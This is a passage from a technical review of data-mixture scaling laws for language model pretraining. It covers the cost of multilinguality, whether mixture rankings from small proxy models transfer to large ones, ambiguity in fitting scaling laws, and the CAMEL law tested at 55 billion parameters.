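Other combinations of N and D, such as a somewhat smaller model trained on more text, would also keep the loss the same. But if the original run had the best split of compute, this combination needs the least compute. At the best split, the ratio of the capacity term to the data term is always β to α, whatever the number of languages. Their sum must also stay the same, so each term must return to its old value.

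| Languages | Model size | Total tokens | Compute | Tokens per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | × 1.18 | × 1.66 | × 1.96 | −17% |
| 4 times | × 1.40 | × 2.74 | × 3.84 | −31% |
| 8 times | × 1.66 | × 4.54 | × 7.5 | −43% |
| 16 times | × 1.96 | × 7.52 | × 14.7 | −53% |

Compute grows almost in proportion to the number of languages. Four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the original compute, so training one large model saves only about 4%. The single model would also take 40% more compute to process each token after training. Its main advantages are that the developer maintains only one model and needs less text in each language, since text is scarcer than compute for most languages.

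Even the 4% is uncertain, because it depends on a very small exponent. If ψ were −0.02 instead of −0.04, and nothing else changed, supporting four times as many languages would take 4.6 times the compute, more than training four separate models.

The law also treats all languages alike. It predicts the same cost for adding Portuguese to a model trained on Spanish as for adding Chinese, although the paper's own transfer scores for the two differ widely. In the experiments, the larger mixtures also contained more languages with little text, and the law doesn't account for repetition. In a 125-billion-token run split equally among 50 languages, each language gets 2.5 billion tokens, so the model trains on MADLAD-400's Swahili text about three times. Some of the effect that the law attributes to the number of languages may therefore come from which languages were included.

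### Is the cost real?

The strongest challenge to the curse comes from *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. English always made up 40% of the tokens, and the other 60% came from between 25 and 400 languages. In one set of runs, each of these languages had a share proportional to how much text it has on the web. The other set used temperature sampling, which makes the shares more even. At the temperature they chose, a language with a thousandth as much text as another gets about an eighth as many tokens.

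| Languages | English loss, natural shares | English loss, flattened shares |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

With natural shares, adding 375 languages did not change the English loss. With flattened shares, the English loss rose steadily, though only by 0.03 nats. Losses for the other languages were also stable with natural shares, and rose by up to about 0.1 nats with flattened ones. Part of that increase came from having fewer tokens for each language. The increase was smaller when the team kept the original languages' tokens fixed and added tokens for the new languages.

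Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the main problems are limited capacity and the poor quality of much of the text in rare languages, not the number of languages. Flattening the languages' shares makes the quality problem worse. Their conclusion contradicts ATLAS less than it seems to, because both sets of results are consistent with the harm from adding languages depending on how much the model trains on them. In the ATLAS experiments every language had an equal share. With natural shares, the languages ranked 26th to 400th take up very few tokens because they have little text, so a model hardly has to learn them. A developer who adds 300 languages at tiny shares will probably not harm the main ones, but can't expect good results in the 300.

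The same study gives evidence about the weight of English in a law like ATLAS. The team trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 90 billion tokens in other languages, plus increasing amounts of English, up to 60% of the data. The average loss on the other languages hardly changed, so English had a weight near zero for these languages as a group once they had plenty of text of their own. When text was scarcer, the choice of helper language mattered more. For a group of Slavic languages, English and Russian worked about equally well as the dominant language up to half of the tokens. Beyond that, Russian was slightly better, and a mixture of the two beat either one alone. A fixed weight can't represent a benefit that depends on how much text the target language has.

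*MultiSlav* (2025) found no loss in performance when it combined a few Slavic languages in one translation model, and adding English either helped or made no difference. For so few and such closely related languages, the ATLAS law would predict only a small loss from sharing the model's capacity anyway.

Other recent work supports the view that adding languages lowers performance. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studied models that read text as images and so have no tokeniser. Results on the original four languages fell on all five benchmarks as more languages were added, even though the data and compute for each language stayed fixed. A larger model more than made up for the loss. Adding languages in a script already in the training data did as much harm as adding languages in new scripts. This differs from the ATLAS scores, where script was the best predictor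 of transfer, but it fits the explanation that a shared script helps by allowing shared tokens, which a model without a tokeniser can't use.

There is also a theoretical argument that the cost could be very small. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, considered embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meanings inside a model. They asked how long the lists must be for every language to have the same structure of meanings, with translations close together. Their construction works as follows:

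1. Start with one list of numbers for each concept, such as "dog" or "cat", shared by all languages.
2. Give each language a short list of its own and attach it to every concept. The German word for "dog" is then the dog list followed by the German list.
3. Choose language lists that are distinct but similar enough for the English and German words for "dog" to stay closer to each other than either is to any word for "cat".

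The number of language lists that fit these conditions grows exponentially with the length of the lists, so the length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 extra numbers are enough for 7,000 languages.

The proof shows that a model has room for many languages, but not that it will learn to use that room. The proof also measures capacity by the length of the lists rather than by N, and it leaves out most of what a language model has to store, such as each language's grammar, idioms and spelling. Bafna and colleagues found that adding languages did hurt small trained models, by an amount that depended on the compute and on how they sampled the languages. The value of φ in the ATLAS law is therefore best understood as describing one training setup, and better data or training methods could lower it.

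### Training afresh or adapting a multilingual model

A developer who wants a model for just one language can train it from scratch or continue training an existing multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches for eight languages at 2 billion parameters. The adapted model, which started from Unimax, was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion tokens for English, the earliest, and 283 billion for Chinese, the latest.

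The comparison counts only the new training, not the trillion tokens already used to train the multilingual model. This is reasonable if someone else has published that model. The crossover comes later for larger models. Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula for the compute required at each size, but the paper prints two different constants for it, so only the general trend is usable. They add that the exact thresholds depend on the multilingual model and its mixture.

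Most languages have too little text to reach the crossover. MADLAD-400 has 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi, for example, so a developer would have to repeat them 18 times to reach even the lowest threshold, and the text would lose much of its value long before that.

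## Whether fits and mixtures from small models hold for large ones

A developer who uses small models to choose the data for a large one may be relying on any of three claims:

- A law fitted to small models predicts the loss of a larger model.
- Mixtures keep their order, so a mixture that beats another in small models also beats it in large ones.
- The best mixture stays the same at every size.

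RegMix depends only on the ranking of data mixtures staying the same from small models to large ones. The additive law of Shukor and colleagues implies that both the ranking and the best mixture stay the same as model size changes, while their joint law allows both to change.

If every possible mixture kept its place in the order, the best one could not change. But researchers can test only a few mixtures, and these can keep their order while the true best mixture moves somewhere in between them. The invented two-domain example used earlier for the joint law shows how. The loss above E in that example is

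1 / (4 h_1^0.5 + 3 h_2^0.5) + (500 h_1 + 400 h_2) / N^0.35

| Weight for domain 1 | Loss above E, 20 billion parameters | Loss above E, 500 billion parameters | Rank at both sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.433 | 0.366 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.328 | 0.257 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.315 | 0.241 | 2 |
| 60% | 0.314 | 0.237 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.322 | 0.242 | 3 |
| 100% | 0.374 | 0.290 | 5 |

The rank correlation between the two sizes is 1, but the best weight for domain 1 rises from 52% to 60%. The change hardly matters here, since using 52% at 500 billion parameters would raise the loss by only 0.0007 nats.

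### Good fits with very different forecasts

Predicting the loss of a much larger model is hard even when the mixture stays the same. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the five-constant Chinchilla law to four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and runs from Llama 3. They used the standard method with 3,125 starting points, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extrapolated all these fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

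Some of this disagreement comes from fitting programs that stop too early. To find out how much, the team developed a search that cannot overlook a better fit:

1. Divide the possible values of the five constants into boxes.
2. For each box, calculate a lower limit on the fitting error of any constants inside it.
3. Discard the box if this limit exceeds the error of the best fit found so far by more than a chosen margin. Otherwise, cut the box into smaller ones and repeat.

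The remaining boxes contain every fit whose error is within that margin of the minimum, so they also limit the loss that any such fit can predict for a larger model. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimisation doesn't always remove the ambiguity. On artificial data, the compute forecasts of two fits within 1% of the minimum error differed by a factor of 75.

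The predicted losses differ much less than the compute forecasts, because loss falls slowly with compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, 14 times Gopher's compute would lower the loss by only about 0.06 nats, or 3%. A law can therefore predict losses to within a few percent and still be nearly useless for estimating the compute needed to reach a target loss. Mixture laws probably have this problem too, because they have more constants to estimate.

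Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 scaling-law papers for choices that can change a study's conclusions. Before the fit, for example, a team may pick a range of model sizes and token counts that excludes the true optimum, or count parameters in a way that distorts the sizes of small models. During the fit, it must choose whether to include intermediate checkpoints, and which formula, error measure and starting points to use. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) describes an analysis in which different optimisers reached notably different constants from similar starting points.

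Readers often can't check these choices. Of the 51 papers, 28 describe how they fitted the curve, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 provide their measurements or models. Among the papers that give their number of data points, most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. The survey found no consensus on how far a law stays accurate beyond the data it was fitted to.

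### Evidence that mixtures keep their order

Some methods tune a mixture on a proxy model and then use it to train the main model. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of data mixing that these methods assume mixtures rank in largely the same order on both models, and they list limited transfer between models among the field's main problems.

*Domain2Vec* (Zhang, Tissue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether data mixtures rank the same for small and large models, using two sources, C4 and a collection of knowledge-rich text. Models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters were trained on six mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one source in steps of 20 points, and their loss was measured on 20 test sets. The ranking of the mixtures by loss depended strongly on the test set but hardly at all on model size, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the two sizes.

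The team concluded that the best mixture is largely independent of model size. The experiment is good evidence about the order of the mixtures, but it can't support that conclusion. The tested weights were 20 points apart, so the best weight could move by several points without changing the order, as in the example above. The Domain2Vec method depends on the best mixture being the same at every model size. It describes each dataset by how its documents divide among 260 clusters of text, then chooses the mixture whose profile is closest to the target's. This calculation doesn't use model size, so it gives the same answer for any model.

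In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) compared proxies of different sizes while developing the training data for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They divided web text into 24 topics. For each mixture of these topics, they trained a small proxy and a model with 1 billion parameters, the latter on 100 billion tokens. They scored each model by its average bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 tasks.

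In Olmix, proxies with 15 million parameters or more had a rank correlation above 0.89 with the large models, while proxies with 1 million parameters had only 0.73. Differences in method may explain why RegMix got a correlation of 0.97 when it used 1-million-parameter models to predict the order of 1-billion-parameter models. RegMix predicted the loss on web pages, an easier target than Olmix's 52 varied tasks. It also used a regression on 512 runs, which averages out much of the noise in any single small model, and its sources differed from each other more than topics within web text do. A developer comparing similar mixtures should probably follow the Olmix result and use larger proxies.

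Olmix settles on proxy models of 30 million parameters and finds that the number of runs must grow in proportion to the number of domains. Its default is three runs per domain plus three, or 75 for 24 topics. If both sizes are trained on 100 tokens per parameter, those 75 runs take about 7% of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run. Olmix also finds that the best type of regression depends on the number of runs, which helps explain why earlier studies recommend different ones. A version of Ye and colleagues' exponential law gave the best results overall.

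Mixtures can also become outdated when their sources change. When developers add or revise a source, the Olmix method keeps the relative weights of the unaffected sources and recalculates only the rest. After five such updates, ending with 64 domains, this method captured 95% of the improvement from recalculating everything, with 74% fewer proxy runs.

In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied mid-training, a later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller amount of high-quality data. They briefly trained copies of one model, each on a single type of data, then averaged the copies' parameters in different proportions. The averaged models' benchmark scores predicted the order of 12 real mixtures with a correlation of 0.92. That test used a single model size, so it doesn't show whether the predictions hold for larger models.

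To test transfer, the team trained a 16-billion-parameter model on the mixture it had found with an 8-billion-parameter model. The mixture beat one that colleagues had tuned by hand. This is weak evidence about scale because both are mixture-of-experts models that use 1.4 billion parameters for each token, so compute per token is about the same. Comparing two mixtures also can't show whether a whole ranking holds.

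### Training settings can change the order

Which dataset works better for a small model can depend on the training settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 125-million-parameter models trained on a web corpus and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original corpus gave better results at one learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the order.

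The team explains this with a single training step. For a learning rate η, the step changes the test loss by approximately

−η g + η² c / 2

Here g measures how well the training data pushes the model in a direction that helps on the test data, and c measures how much the curvature of the loss works against a large step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dataset 1 has g = 1.0 and c = 0.8, and dataset 2 has g = 0.9 and c = 0.4. Dataset 1 lowers the loss more when η = 0.1 (by 0.096 against 0.088), but dataset 2 lowers it more when η = 1 (by 0.7 against 0.6).

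Studies usually train every proxy with the same settings to make the comparison fair. But developers later tune the large model's settings to the dataset they chose, so Wang and colleagues argue that a proxy should predict which dataset will be best after tuning. They propose training the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which makes the curvature term negligible.

They tested this on 23 datasets, with target models of up to 1 billion parameters and separate tuning for each dataset. Three kinds of proxy had rank correlations with a larger GPT-2 model below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones. They also calculated that, with ordinary rates, trying only the proxy's top few datasets could make the target model's loss more than 0.25 nats worse.

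The remedy has narrower uses than these numbers suggest. Only 10 of the 23 datasets were different domain mixtures. The others differed in filtering, removal of duplicates or overall source, and datasets that differ that much are easier to rank. The mathematical proof covers a simplified type of network, and the experiments did not include repeated data. A proxy trained at a very low learning rate also learns much less than a normal model, so its loss can't be used to fit a law that predicts a large model's final loss.

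### Why the best mixture can move

*AutoScale* (2024) reports that mixtures that do well at small scale may lose their advantage at larger scale. Its method estimates the best mixtures for small training budgets, then extrapolates from them to a mixture for a larger budget. With GPT-2 Large, perplexity fell 28% faster than with the baseline methods. The Olmix paper lists AutoScale's trial models as the same size as the target model, so these results are mainly evidence about longer training rather than larger models.

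*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* offers a theory of why the best mixture moves. It gives the loss on domain i as

L_i = E_i + c_i / x_i^b_i + A_i / (h_i D)^a_i

The middle term comes from the competition for capacity described earlier. In it, x_i is the capacity that the model uses for domain i. The model divides its total capacity N among the domains in the way that minimises its training loss. The last term is noise from learning each skill from a limited number of examples.

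If competition for capacity were the only effect, the best training weights h would equal the target weights w at every model size. The ideal division of capacity minimises the average loss under w, and training with h = w minimises that same loss.

The noise term does move them. If it were the only term and all the a_i were equal to a, the best weights would be proportional to

(w_i A_i)^(1/(1+a))

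so harder domains, with a larger A_i, would get more than their target weight. With both terms, the best mixture lies between the two answers. In the next example, two domains are equally important and identical except that A_i is twice as large for domain 1. All the exponents are 0.5.

| Size of the noise term relative to the capacity term | Best weight for domain 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
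| 1 | 59% |
| 10 | 61% |
| Noise only | 61% |

Training the same model for longer shrinks the noise term and moves the best mixture towards the target weights. Making the model larger without adding tokens shrinks the capacity term and moves the best mixture towards the harder domain. If model size and token count both grow, the direction depends on which term falls faster, so a developer can't predict it from model size alone.

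The paper tested the theory in two experiments. In the first, the team fitted the law to models with 200 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, then predicted the best mixture for a model with 700 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens. The predicted mixture gave the larger model a lower loss than either the small model's best mixture or the additive law's mixture. In the second, the team extrapolated from 122 million to 1 billion parameters. The predicted mixture again beat the small model's best mixture, and it matched one from Shukor and colleagues, who had fitted the additive law to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

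These are the cleanest tests of a shift, because the same fitted constants produced both the small-scale mixture and the extrapolated one. But they cover only two increases in scale, neither beyond 1 billion parameters. Model size (N) and training length (D) rose together in both, so the experiments can't show which one caused the shift.

### A test with 55 billion parameters

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* tests its law, called CAMEL, on a much larger model. The law is

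L(h, M) = C + Σ_i K_i / (η_i^α_i × M^β_i)

where M is the size of the model. The sum runs over hidden domains, such as factual recall or reasoning, and η_i is the share of the training data that belongs to hidden domain i. Each source can contribute to several hidden domains, so

η_i = Σ_j t_ij h_j

where t_ij is the share of source j that belongs to hidden domain i. Using five hidden domains gave the lowest error.

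The derivation also starts from competition for capacity. If all domains have the same exponent a and are equally hard, each one gets capacity in proportion to η_i^(1/(a+1)). With a = 0.5, domains with 80% and 20% of the data would get 72% and 28% of the capacity. This leads to α_i = a/(a+1) and β_i = a.

If all the β_i are equal, M multiplies every term by the same factor, so the mixture with the lowest loss is the same at every size. In the fitted law, that mixture can shift only if some domains benefit more from size than others. A preliminary experiment found such a difference between mathematics and knowledge text. Going from the small to the large model lowered the loss on knowledge 4.3 times as much as going from the small to the medium one. For mathematics, the ratio was 2.4, so its gains levelled off sooner.

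The team fitted the law to 66 runs, with 11 mixtures at each of six model sizes. The models were all mixture-of-experts models, from 590 million parameters (12 million active) to 7 billion (150 million active). Each model first went through ordinary pretraining, then trained on 20 billion tokens of English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge text in varying proportions. The law has no D because the second stage was the same length in every run.

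For the loss test, the team held out the next model size up, with 12 layers instead of 10 and roughly 1.7 times as many parameters. CAMEL had a lower error than the exponential law and the laws of Shukor and colleagues at every number of fitting runs tried, from 18 to all 66. The extrapolation was short, and the mixtures were similar, since each one except the reference raised or lowered a single domain's weight by 20%.

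A further step converts losses into benchmark accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = C_b + A_b / (1 + exp(k_b · L + B_b))

L is a list of losses on different test sets, and k_b contains a coefficient for each one. If C_b is 0.25 and A_b is 0.6, accuracy can rise from 25%, the chance level with four answer choices, to 85%. The errors were low on 14 benchmarks, but this step uses more than 200 test sets, so the fit for each benchmark has more coefficients than its 80 checkpoints. The 20 test checkpoints came from the same collection, so they are a weak test of whether the fit extrapolates to a larger model.

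Finally, the team used each method to choose mixtures for a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The scores are weighted averages over seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Goal | Mixture tuned on small models | Exponential law | Law of Shukor and colleagues | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.4 | 51.9 | 52.6 | 53.2 |
| Mathematics | 44.8 | 47.9 | 49.4 | 49.7 |
| Code | 49.7 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 52.8 |
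| Knowledge | 55.1 | 55.0 | 55.9 | 56.5 |

CAMEL did best for every goal, and its balanced mixture also beat a human-designed one, which scored 49.6. But its lead over the law of Shukor and colleagues is small. For the balanced goal, HumanEval adds about 0.45 points to that lead, a difference of five out of 164 programming problems.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula either. The team fitted CAMEL to more runs at the smallest and largest sizes than in between, but fitted the other laws to runs spread evenly across sizes. According to the paper's summary, the uneven arrangement gives better predictions.

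Under the fitted law, the best mixture for the balanced goal has more knowledge data and less mathematics and code as models grow. The team attributes this to larger models absorbing knowledge more efficiently. Competition for capacity can't be the whole reason, because by the argument above it doesn't change the lowest-loss mixture if the sources can be combined to match the target. The CAMEL derivation avoids this conclusion only by assuming that total demand for capacity stays nearly constant when the mixture changes.

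The S-shaped accuracy curves could also produce a shift. Once accuracy on a mathematics benchmark levels off, more mathematics data adds little to the average score, even if it still lowers the loss. The direct evidence for a shift is weaker than it looks in the table, because the mixture tuned on small models came from a different method. That method, rather than the change in size, may explain the lower scores. A better test would train the 55-billion-parameter model on the mixture that CAMEL recommends for a small one.

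### What the scores measure

An MRE of 1%, or 0.025 nats on a loss of 2.5 nats, is larger than the difference in loss between many competing mixtures. An error that is the same for every mixture doesn't change their ranking, as with law A in the earlier example. But if the errors are independent and normally distributed, a developer choosing between two mixtures whose true losses differ by 0.02 nats would pick the worse one about a third of the time. Papers that report only an average error don't show how much of it is common to all the mixtures.

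R² depends on how widely the held-out losses are spread. Suppose a law has a root-mean-square error of 0.02 nats. If the held-out runs differ in size and their losses have a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, R² is 0.99. If the runs differ only in mixture and the standard deviation is 0.025 nats, R² is 0.36 with the same errors. R² values from different studies are therefore not comparable, and a high R² across many model sizes is weak evidence that the law can predict which mixture is better.

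A rank correlation measures order directly, but it weights mistakes at the top and bottom equally. Swapping the best two of six mixtures gives a correlation of 0.94, and swapping the best two of 64 gives one above 0.9999. Such a swap is often harmless because the top two mixtures usually have similar losses.

The most useful score for a developer is how much worse the chosen mixture is than the best one at the target size. Wang and colleagues measure this gap in loss, and Sedova and colleagues convert it into wasted tokens. The next table uses the corrected Chinchilla law to convert extra loss into wasted compute, the share of compute a developer could have saved by reaching the same loss with the better mixture.

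| Extra loss from the wrong mixture (nats) | Wasted compute, run of 10^21 operations | Wasted compute, run of Gopher's size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 4% |
| 0.005 | 6% | 16% |
| 0.010 | 11% | 29% |
| 0.025 | 24% | 56% |

The same gap in loss wastes a larger share of a large run because loss falls more slowly at that scale. However, the gap may shrink with scale, as in the two-domain example. Few studies measure it for large models because doing so requires training several mixtures at the target size.

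### How far the tests reach

The table compares the main tests on larger models or new mixtures. The ratio is the largest tested size divided by the largest size used to fit the law or choose the mixture.

| Law or method | Sizes used | Largest size tested | Ratio | Test mixtures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 million–16 billion | 70 billion | 4.4 | 1 | Better than Gopher |
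| Exponential law | 70–410 million | 1 billion | 2.4 | 2 | Correct order, predicted losses too low |
| BiMix | 280 million | 280 million | 1 | 2 | R² of 0.97 on the Pile |
| RegMix | 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 | 64 | Rank correlation of 0.97 |
| Additive law | 412 million–1.4 billion | 7 billion | 5 | 5 | MRE of 1.39%, at 3 billion |
| Joint law | 412 million–1.4 billion | 7 billion | 5 | 5 | MRE of 1.30%, at 3 billion |
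| Capacity and noise law | 122 million | 1 billion | 8 | 3 | Beat the small model's best mixture |
| CAMEL | 590 million–7 billion | 55 billion | 8 | 5 | 53.2%, against 52.6% for the next best law |
| Law for scarce German text | 101–340 million | 539 million | 1.6 | – | R² of 0.65, 58% of tokens wasted |
| InfoLaw | 252 million–1.2 billion | 7 billion | 6 | 25, at 1.2 billion | Average error of 0.15% |
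| Family law | 85 million | 1.2 billion | 14 | 4 | Relative losses 0.7% below equal shares |
| ShapleyLaw | 50 million–1.46 billion | 3.17 billion | 2.2 | 4 | Errors of 0.004 to 0.018 |
| ATLAS | 10 million–4.3 billion | 8 billion | 1.9 | – | R² of 0.89, including a smaller size |

The scores measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the laws. RegMix has by far the largest ratio, but it predicts only how mixtures rank. The ratios of 8 and 14 for the capacity and noise law, CAMEL and the family law come from tests of the chosen mixture rather than the predicted loss. When researchers compared a mixture law's predicted losses with those of larger models, the models were at most about six times the size of the largest model used to fit the law.

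Public evidence above 8 billion parameters is thin. Dense models apply all their parameters to every token, and none of the following studies tests several mixtures on a dense model with more than 8 billion parameters. CAMEL's 55-billion-parameter model and MergeMix's 16-billion-parameter model each use fewer than 1.5 billion parameters per token. The Chinchilla test and the 25.1-billion-parameter test of the Farseer law used large dense models but did not compare mixtures. The Olmix team used its method to develop Olmo 3, which includes a 32-billion-parameter model, but the team's rank correlations are for 1-billion-parameter targets.
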